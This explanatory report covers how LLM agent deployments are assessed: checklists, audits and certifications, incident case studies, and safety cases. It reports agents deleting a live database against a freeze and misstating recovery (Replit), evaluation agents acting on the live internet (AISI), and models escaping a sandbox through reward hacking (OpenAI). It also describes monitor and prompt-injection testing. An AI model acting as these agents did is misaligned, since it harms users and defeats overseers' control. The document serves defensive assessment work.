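A completed checklist has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19, because 95% of safe deployments and 80% of unsafe ones complete it. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability that a deployment is safe from 50% to 54%. Passing the test has a ratio of 4, because 80% of safe deployments and 20% of unsafe ones pass, and it raises the probability to 80%. The test is better evidence because far fewer unsafe deployments pass it, even though it also fails 20% of safe ones.

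In this example, a deployment with an incomplete checklist is as likely to be unsafe as one that failed a test. But only 25 of the 200 deployments have incomplete checklists, and they include only 20 of the 100 unsafe ones. Someone reviewing many agents could therefore use checklists to find a few obvious problems with little effort, but shouldn't approve the other 175 deployments just because their checklists are complete.

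Further checklists add almost nothing to the first if the same employee fills them all in from the same documents, as is likely in practice. If that employee wrongly believes that the guardrail scans every page, every form will repeat the mistake. If ten checklists were instead independent, each with a ratio of 1.19, they would together raise the probability to about 85%, which is better than the test.

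The ratio can also change when people start to rely on the checklist, even if the form stays the same. Suppose clients begin to refuse any supplier without a completed checklist, and soon 99% of safe operators and 98% of unsafe ones have one. If half of all operators are safe, the probability that an operator with a completed checklist is safe is then 50.3%, so the checklist is almost worthless as evidence.

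The value of a ticked item as evidence of safety depends mostly on how hard it would be for an unsafe operator to get the same tick. Such an operator could write a policy on prompt injection in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to get a clean result from outside testers who know how the agent works.

### Who checks, and how long the result holds

Several kinds of checklist already apply to agents, and they differ in who does the checking.

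| Form | Who checks | What they examine | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment form | The operator | Whatever the person filling it in knows or looks up | Until the agent changes |
| Configuration audit | Software that the operator runs | The settings that its developers wrote checks for | Until someone changes a setting |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | A sample of records about the controls in scope | It describes a past date or period, and clients usually want one from the last year |
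| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | A sample of documents, records and interviews | Three years, with a shorter audit each year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A specialist company runs attack tests, and an auditor reviews the evidence | The agent's behaviour under attack, as well as policies and records | One year, with new tests each quarter |

Self-assessment forms include the security questionnaires that clients send to suppliers. The person answering decides how much to check, so a "yes" may be based on a test from this morning or a conversation from last year.

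NIST plans to produce more detailed lists for agents, called *control overlays*. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls, with guidance, that adapt NIST's general security baselines to a particular use. Two of the planned overlays concern agents. According to Digital Health Insights, one covers single agents such as coding assistants, and the other covers several agents that coordinate complex workflows.

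Neither overlay was available in draft when NIST last updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026. That update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because a September executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The page still lists both overlays as "proposed use cases", and the only draft it links is an annotated outline for predictive systems. A supplier who claims to comply with NIST's overlay for agents should therefore be able to point to a newer document. Even finished overlays will be lists of controls, so somebody will still have to check whether an operator has applied them.

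Configuration audits avoid some of the problems with forms. OpenClaw, the open-source agent with the inconsistent risk matrix, includes a command that checks an installation for risky settings, such as loose file permissions or a control interface open to the network. These audits read the actual settings, their results aren't biased by an interest in launching, and running them takes so little effort that an operator can do it every day. They provide good evidence that a control is installed, but they don't show whether the control is enough, and they miss any mistake their developers didn't anticipate.

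SOC 2 is a reporting standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for companies that handle other organisations' data. A Type 1 report assesses whether controls were suitably designed and in place on one date, while a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A client who wants to know whether the guardrail kept running needs a Type 2 report.

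Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose the operator made 400 changes to the research agent's settings in a year, and the auditor checks 25 at random for a manager's approval. If 40 of the 400 had no approval, the auditor would miss all of them about 7% of the time. Sampling is reasonable for routine controls, but it offers little protection when a single unapproved change, such as turning off the address check, can expose a client's plans. The client should also check the report's scope, because a SOC 2 report on the operator's file storage may not cover the agent.

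ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification to it shows that an operator has a working process for assessing AI risks and assigning responsibility for them. It doesn't show that a particular agent resists attack or that the estimates in the operator's risk register are good.

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to testing the agent itself. It covers areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps, then tests the live system for problems including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British certification company BSI, also combines adversarial testing with a structured audit.

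This gives better evidence than a policy, but AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and runs the attacks. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference site on software quality, cautions that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. The separate auditor gives some protection against this conflict of interest. Schellman, one of the audit firms, says it only assesses applicants and doesn't advise them. But an auditor who reviews AIUC's test results without repeating the tests still relies on the quality of AIUC's attacks, so a client should ask whether the attackers adapted to the agent's defences.

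An applicant can also meet some of the certificate's requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone, so the same certificate may cover both evidence that the agent withstood an attack and evidence that a policy exists. The client needs to know which model version, tools and data flows the audit covered. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but the agent's model can still change between tests.

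### Certified organisations and insurance claims

The best-known evidence that completing a security checklist is associated with better outcomes comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme built on five basic technical controls. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies the assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus uses the same controls but adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems. Organisations renew their certificates every year.

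In October 2024 a UK minister said that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without one. The published speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presents this as proof that the scheme makes organisations more secure. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) reports an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer claims.

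These are large differences, but the organisations chose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate. Organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are probably already more careful than most.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the claim rate is 1.9% for certified organisations and 8.2% for the rest. The certified organisations' rate is 77% lower, even though certification did nothing to protect them.

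Even if every certified organisation is careful and every other one is careless, selection can explain the full 92% gap only if careful organisations claim less than a twelfth as often as careless ones. So the certificate may well have some effect, unless certified and uncertified organisations also differ in their insurance. They might, since many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often free, according to CyberSmart. An organisation that got its policy this way may forget about it and never claim, while one that buys cyber insurance separately may do so because it expects trouble.

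Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a survey for the UK government, also points to selection. It covered 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait Consulting suggests that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", or overconfident about what they would have done. Holders also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others, although certification itself may have made them more worried.

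The controls seem to work against the problems they target. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. This is evidence of what the controls can do when in place, and it doesn't depend on who volunteers for a certificate, but it doesn't show how many certificate holders keep the controls in place all year.

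Selection matters less to a client than to an operator. An operator wants to know whether getting certified would make it safer, while a client only wants to know which supplier is less likely to have an incident. A certificate can indicate that even if it merely identifies organisations that were already careful. But if every client demands one, careless suppliers will get it too, and it will identify careful ones less well. The minister also said that organisations which require the certificate have fewer incidents through their suppliers, which suggests that requiring it doesn't destroy its value. But these organisations probably also supervise their suppliers more closely in other ways, which could also explain the difference.

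None of this shows how well a checklist protects an agent. One of the five controls in Cyber Essentials is to install security updates, which can completely remove a known software flaw, but no item on an agent's checklist completely removes its vulnerability to prompt injection. The operator of the research agent could hold a valid Cyber Essentials certificate while an attacker uses a planted page to extract a client's plans.

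### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up, of faking compliance. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and similar assessments. According to Sherry's article *The Delve Scandal* in the magazine *Inc.*, the author alleged that clients received identical audit reports, that the evidence included board meetings and tests that never took place, and that auditors approved reports without proper checks.

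Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that some overlap between reports is normal because clients adopt standard sets of controls. Two weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a coordinated cyberattack and smear campaign, but also wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests.

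The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Neither The Tech nor Sherry established that any report was fraudulent, so the case doesn't show how common false certificates are.

Wispr Flow, a Delve client, carried out an internal audit after the accusations and found gaps "between policy and implementation", Sherry reports, meaning that some measures existed on paper but weren't fully installed. This doesn't establish who was at fault, since Delve holds its customers responsible for reviewing and finalising their own documents.

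Delve's point about standard controls is partly right. Two companies that both encrypt their laptops can reasonably use the same words to say so, but they are unlikely to face exactly the same risks. The AICPA takes a similar view. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) doesn't mention Delve, but warns that some audits fall short of professional standards because they aren't designed around the client's own risks and end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

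If an audit firm would issue the same report whatever it found, safe and unsafe clients are equally likely to receive it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the report is no evidence about whether a client is safe. Even a careful reader can't detect this from one report, because a template can look thorough.

In the AICPA's peer review system, accountants inspect each other's firms, and they must include SOC 2 work if a firm does any. According to guidance described in Journal of Accountancy, reviewing one file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewers may compare about five audits led by different partners with each other and with the previous year's. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early, starting in June 2026.

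A client can't inspect an audit firm's files, but it can check whether the risk assessment contains details specific to the supplier. An assessment of the research agent should mention that the agent keeps notes between tasks and that its web requests can leak them. The client learns little about the supplier from an assessment that could describe any software company. This matters because companies that rely on flawed certificates may bear the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

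### What checklists are good for

Checklists are cheap, and without them many organisations would realistically have no outside check. Cyber Essentials seemed to be the only external security assurance for 53% of the certificate holders in the Pye Tait Consulting survey. A small firm that would never pay for two weeks of penetration testing can still learn from a checklist that its agent shouldn't run under an administrator's account.

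Asking every supplier the same questions also helps. A client with 50 suppliers can't read 50 risk registers that each use a different scale, but it can quickly see which three suppliers left the box for logging empty. Checklists also suit mistakes that people already understand and know how to fix. For example, a reviewer can find that three agents share one password without the help of an adaptive attacker, but needs to check again after every change.

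A completed checklist is weaker evidence of safety when completing it becomes the goal. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver argues from an accountant's point of view that people have already turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". An operator that needs to tick a box for its guardrail can buy the cheapest filter on the market. Spending the same time on clearing the agent's memory might protect its clients better, but that work doesn't count if the checklist has no box for it.

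Like a risk register, a checklist can also omit new risks and risks that arise only when capabilities are combined, such as memory and web access. If a whole industry uses the same checklist, every operator may miss the same risks. Operators also assess themselves, so the conflict of interest that affects their risk scores also affects which items they tick.

Better wording can fix some of this. Each box in the right-hand column below includes something that another person could check.

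| Usual box | Box that someone else could check |
|---|---|
| Input guardrail in place | In November the guardrail scanned every page that the agent opened, and the two counts are attached |
| No client data in memory | On 3 December the office manager searched the agent's memory for every client's name and found none |
| Least-privilege access | The current version tried to save a file outside the reports folder, and the system refused |

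These take longer to complete, perhaps an hour instead of a minute, and an operator could still lie. But a merely careless operator can't complete them without discovering the problem. An office manager who relied on the instructions to staff could have ticked "no client data in memory" in good faith while the two notes that the penetration testers found were still there. A search for the client's name would probably have turned them up.

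To look for risks that no box covers, the operator can end the checklist with an open question, such as "What can this agent do now that it couldn't do when we wrote this list?" Whoever completes the form can't answer that with a tick, so they have to look at the agent.

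## What have incidents shown about assessments made beforehand?

In the best-documented incidents with LLM agents, somebody had already described the general risk, but the operators had relied on a control that was weaker than they thought or on an outdated judgement. The same questions apply to each of the four cases below: whether the risk was in a public catalogue, what the operator had assumed or recorded, which control was missing or failed, and whether a register, a test or a proof would have caught the problem.

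### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent such changes. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

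The general risk was well known. OWASP's list of LLM risks already included excessive agency, which covers unnecessary permissions. Neither Replit nor Lemkin seems to have published a risk assessment made before the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether they had considered this particular failure.

Lemkin was relying on a code freeze that was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. A permission setting can rule out a deletion, whereas an instruction may only make it less likely. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database and Tried to Cover It Up* lists database separation and safer rollback among Replit's later fixes, which suggests that the agent could previously reach live data while working on unfinished code.

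Lemkin didn't know about a second control, a rollback that covers database changes. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described it, but the agent said that nobody could undo the deletion, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. An operator that lists "restore from backup" as a control should have someone practise it without needing the agent's instructions.

### OpenClaw's exposed control interfaces

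In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. According to MITRE, which investigated the case, the researcher could read the credentials for connected applications and get the agents to run commands. Exposed control panels were a problem long before LLM agents, and ATLAS has an entry for attackers who scan for them.

OpenClaw's threat model is dated 4 February, ten days after the date MITRE gives for the exposure, so it can't show what the project expected beforehand. There seems to be no earlier public assessment. The threat model does show how a risk that had already occurred can still rank low. OpenClaw's gateway checks who is connecting and passes messages to the agent. The threat model rates the discovery of exposed gateways as a medium residual risk and leaves it out of the 13-row matrix that sets the order of work.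 By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but a user who changes that setting removes the protection.

A medium rating is defensible if the attacker learns only that a gateway exists. Most of the harm comes next, when the attacker takes the credentials. OpenClaw rates stolen credentials high in a separate entry, but the routes listed there are malware, unauthorised access to a device and exposed backups. None of the project's three attack chains starts with finding a gateway. Neither entry therefore covers the researcher's whole path, though each looks reasonable by itself. An attack tree with "a stranger gets the credentials" at its root would probably have connected the two.

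OpenClaw's current *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)* entry has the same rating and recommendations as in February. In February nothing was explicitly out of scope, but OpenClaw now includes public internet exposure among the reports it treats as out of scope or false positives. This is a fair position for a developer, because the person who installs the software decides whether to put it online. But an operator that copied this scope into its own risk register would leave out a risk that only the operator can control.

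MITRE also looked at three other OpenClaw cases. It counted seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but found that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. An assessor who worked only from the catalogue that January could therefore have missed attacks that other people knew about. MITRE was still looking for mitigations for three of the techniques in its table.

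One of these cases resembles that of the research agent. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions that stayed in OpenClaw's later prompts. MITRE attributes such problems partly to memory that stores web text and the user's commands in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. MITRE also found that destructive operations needed no approval, although OpenClaw's threat model lists an approval step for dangerous commands as an existing control. The two accounts may describe different settings. If so, a register should record which setting the control depends on.

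### An accepted risk at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no resulting harm.

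AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, but writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a risk register entry going out of date. The incident report doesn't give the original scores or reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the judgement was sound when AISI made it.

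Several controls were missing. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for these runs, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The instructions didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope.

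Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls around it. Bhushan designs authorisation systems for companies and so has a stake in the subject, but the distinction helps with choosing controls. A stronger sandbox would have done little for AISI, while a short list of permitted sites might have prevented most of the trouble. Bhushan's claim that the environment did exactly what AISI built it to do goes too far, because the prompts were faulty.

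### OpenAI's tested sandbox

OpenAI had a containment failure the same month. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

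There seems to be no public risk assessment from before these evaluations, but OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents then exploited previously unknown flaws. During the evaluations, OpenAI also wasn't using its public products' safeguards or its monitors of the models' written reasoning. It later found, on the same kind of task, that ChatGPT's standard software and instructions can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An assessment of the public product would therefore have been a poor guide to the same model in a research setting.

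An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July didn't learn of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff also reviewed a monitoring alert on 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

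The general risk in both evaluations was already known. OpenAI blames the breach partly on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It links to an example from about a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Khoo and colleagues' framework for registers also includes failures without an attacker. But a row for "the agent may pursue its task in unintended ways" would have been as hard to score as one for "prompt injection". AISI writes that it didn't anticipate the extent or severity of what happened.

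### Would a register, a test or a proof have caught them?

It is fairer to judge an assessment by what a competent assessor could have found with ordinary effort and no knowledge of the outcome, because anyone can describe the risk after an incident. What the assessor could have found is a matter of judgement, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | Register | Test | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
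| Replit | Probably, if the row had to say what enforces the freeze | Probably, by giving the agent many tasks on a copy of the data during a freeze | It could show that no deletion reaches the live database during a freeze, if every command goes through a monitor |
| OpenClaw | Only if it joined finding the gateway to taking the credentials | Yes, a scan from outside would find an open interface quickly | It could cover the login check, but not a user's decision to switch it off |
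| AISI | Yes, if a new model had triggered a review of the accepted risk | Probably, with trial runs on a simulated internet | It could show that agents reach only listed sites, but not that they behave well there |
| OpenAI | Unclear, since no earlier register is public | A test took place and didn't find the flaws | Only if it covered the faulty software, which such proofs usually assume is correct |

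For AISI, a rough calculation suggests how large the trial would have to be. Almost all the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. If each run had that chance independently, ten trial runs would show at least one such action about 90% of the time:

1 − (34 ÷ 43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The true figure is probably lower, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The models might also behave differently on a simulated internet if they noticed it wasn't real.

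Claims made after an incident about what would have caught it also deserve some caution. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI had improved a monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system benefits from that work, its success on the same events is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different incident.

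The easiest questions that went unasked were about controls people believed they already had. Without a new catalogue or a clever attack, someone could have asked what would happen if Replit's agent ignored the freeze, or whether AISI's old decision on internet access still applied to Mythos 5.

### What the October 2026 practices ask for

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for such events and responding to them. As in NIST's overlay project, "super intelligence" (SI) means AI.

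| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

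Several of the detailed recommendations match gaps in the AISI and OpenAI cases. The agencies want agents to have only the network access they need, preferably through a strict list of approved destinations and a monitored gateway. They also recommend stating the limits of the task in the instructions, and designing controls with the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Organisations should agree on severity criteria before an incident, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Clear criteria might have helped the on-call staff at OpenAI in June. Stating the limits of the task is also sensible, but Replit's freeze shows that it can't be the only control.

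*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That warning will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to review.

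It is less clear whether the practices apply to an ordinary operator. NIST, NSA and CISA address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, and add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In a press release a few days later, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt them. The research agent works on short tasks and a person reads its reports, so its operator is outside the main audience. The operator could still follow the advice on network access and drills with little effort.

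The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that breaks an operator's explicit or implicit limits when neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Replit's deletion would fit this definition, and so would the AISI and OpenAI cases. A leak caused by a planted web page would not, because the agencies count an injected instruction as directing the agent. It would still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition. An operator that logged only control incidents would therefore leave out prompt injection, the attack it has most reason to worry about.

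### What incident records leave out

Incidents are good evidence that something can happen. The Replit case is reason enough to keep a row for deleted data in the register of any agent that can write to a live database. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because a rate needs a denominator:

Failure rate = incidents ÷ (deployments × time)

A likelihood score based on news reports is a guess, because nobody publishes a reliable count of agents in use. If 20 operators report leaks from research agents in a year, the rate is 1% with 2,000 such agents in use and 0.001% with two million.

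AISI is unusual in giving the number of runs. But its overall rate of 8% (10 of 122) combines models with very different results. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. AISI had also removed safeguards that public products have, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The research agent's operator therefore shouldn't enter 8% in its register.

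The number of incidents is uncertain too. Johnson reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. That is a guess about events that nobody detected, but AISI takes the possibility seriously enough to be auditing its past evaluations. Organisations that monitor their agents and publish what they find will look worse in any count than those that do neither. A count would overstate the harm if it treated MITRE's four OpenClaw cases as attacks on victims, because all four describe what security researchers found or demonstrated.

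The record of even a well-known incident can be wrong. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to permanent data loss, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, says that Replit recovered the data. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, so an assessor using the case to score impact should look for a better source.

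Prevented incidents are missing altogether, which can make assessments look worse than they are. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 operators list a certain leak in their registers and 2% of them suffer it in a year, while 1,000 operators don't list it and 6% suffer it. That gives 100 leaks in the first group and 60 in the second. Someone who studied only the 160 leaks would find that 63% of the victims had listed the risk, and might conclude that registers are useless, although the operators who listed it had a third of the leak rate. (As with Cyber Essentials, selection could explain some of that difference.)

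Most work to improve incident records is still being planned. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

An operator can collect some of the missing data by recording near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define these as events that didn't become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so, and the operator can apply the same idea to planted web pages. If the research agent opens 30,000 pages in a quarter and the address check stops six requests that contain private notes, the rate for that agent is one stopped request per 5,000 pages. That rate leaves out attempts the check missed, so the operator should also search a sample of the saved pages and reports for attacks that got through.

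## How can different kinds of evidence be combined into a case for deployment?

An operator can combine a proof, a test and a set of logs by stating one claim about its agent and writing down how each piece of evidence supports part of that claim. The result is an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. It contains:

- a claim, with the conditions under which it applies
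- an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones
- evidence for each smaller claim
- *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the claim if they turned out to be right

The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Suppose testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded. To claim from this evidence that no planted page will leak a client's plans, the operator has to argue that the testers were at least as capable as a likely attacker and that they attacked the same agent that employees use. Rushby points out in *Safety Cases for Certification* that standards usually define only the evidence and leave the claims and arguments implicit, which makes it hard to tell whether the evidence meets the standard's intent. Checklists have the same weakness.

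### From reactors to agents

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations from 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. By 2014, three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that runs from the main claim at the top to the evidence at the bottom.

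Researchers and developers have applied safety cases to the most capable AI models since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work uses the term without following the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in the argument. But many AI safety cases argue mainly that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing dangerous. An operator can't redo the model's training, but can still base its case on how it designed the rest of the agent and use tests to check that design.

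Engineers have historically treated safety cases and security cases separately. A security case can weaken even if the system stays the same, because attackers adapt. Agents add another difficulty because traditional cases assume a fairly stable system whose changes people manage, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes. It recommends that cases for agents track delegated authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would invalidate the argument. Few tools do this yet. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most papers on monitoring agents specify local safeguards but don't give a full chain from the requirements to evidence that an auditor could use.

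### A case for the research agent

Suppose the operator wants the research agent to tailor reports to individual clients, so it lets the agent read a client's private folder. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI systems with bodies, such as robots, recommends that the main claim identify the system and model versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. The operator's claim could be:

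*Version 12 of the research agent runs the November release of model X and has four tools: search, open a page, read one client's folder, and save a report. Employees use it for two-page reports, which they read before sending. In a year, the chance that a planted web page discloses a client's plans is below 5%, and the chance that one slants a recommendation that reaches a client is below 30%.*

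The argument divides this into five parts. All the results below are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | State of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web request carries a client's plans | A proof that the monitor blocks web access once the agent has opened a private file | A tool might reach the web without going through the monitor | Answered: the office network blocks every other route |
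| The finished report doesn't carry the plans to an outsider | None of 750 adaptive attacks succeeded | A real attacker may be better than the testers | Open |
| Few slanted reports reach a client | 45 of the 750 attacks slanted the report, and employees caught 30 of them | The employees knew that a test was under way | Open |
| The controls are still running | Every morning a script opens a dummy private file and requests a web page, and the logs show that the monitor refused | The script might test a different copy of the agent | Answered: it uses the live one |
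| The operator can stop an attack quickly | In a rehearsal, staff shut the agent down 11 minutes after the alarm | The rehearsal took place on a weekday morning | Open until staff repeat it at a weekend |

The test of finished reports covers a gap in the proof. When a reader's software loads an image whose address contains the plans, the request is not visible to the monitor.

The shutdown rehearsal supports a claim about the size of the loss, because an agent that keeps running all weekend could expose many clients instead of one. It doesn't make a first leak less likely, and staff can't retrieve plans that have already leaked, however fast they react.

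Three doubts remain, so the director who answers to clients has to decide whether to accept them. Feakins and colleagues describe a useful test from UK safety law, under which a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop reducing the risk once the money and effort needed to do more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The director should therefore ask which easy measures the operator hasn't tried yet. Removing all images from finished reports would probably be one.

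### Adding up the evidence

An attacker could get the plans out through a web request or through the finished report. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Xiaowei Huang, 2026) gives rules for combining different kinds of evidence. A proof contributes no risk as long as its assumptions hold. The operator still has to allow for an assumption failing, and its engineers estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, a 1% chance per year that this leads to a leak.

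For the report, 750 clean attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% per attack. If the agent meets ten planted pages in a year, the bound for the year is

1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 3.9%

The chance of a leak by either route is at most the sum of the two figures, 4.9%, just under the limit. This holds even if the two routes depend on each other, because any overlap makes the true chance smaller than the sum. With only 300 clean attempts, the total would have been more than 10%. The operator can use the same calculation to find how much testing its claim requires.

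For slanted reports, 15 of the 750 attacks (2%) got past the employees. The chance of at least one getting past them in a year is therefore about 18%, or 27% at the upper end of the margin of error. The chances that each limit is wrong also add up, so if the operator has 95% confidence in each of its two limits, it can count on only 90% confidence that both hold.

The total of 4.9% leaves almost no room for error. If the agent encounters 20 planted pages instead of ten, the total rises to nearly 9%. The figure also assumes that future attacks resemble the testers' attacks, so the doubt about better attackers remains open. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue against reducing confidence in a case to a single number. They also want readers to examine the doubts people have raised and those nobody could resolve.

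Evidence can also look more varied than it is. If the engineer who wrote the proof's assumptions and the testers who planned the attacks used the same diagram, a tool missing from the diagram would be missing from both the assumptions and the attack plan. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. Huang reports that a monitor agreed with a benchmark on 161 failures, when about 93 would be expected by chance. That agreement doesn't confirm the benchmark's verdicts, because the monitor had learned from them.

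The example comes from a trial of what Huang calls an *assurance ledger*, which sorts every requirement into one of three groups: established, addressed by some method but not established, or not addressed. The trial used 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for an imaginary phone company, with a model from early 2025. The benchmark's scoring failed 231 runs. Huang then added a checker for 19 written rules, a check on whether the agent's actions fitted what it had read, and the monitor. The benchmark and these three additions together flagged 407 runs.

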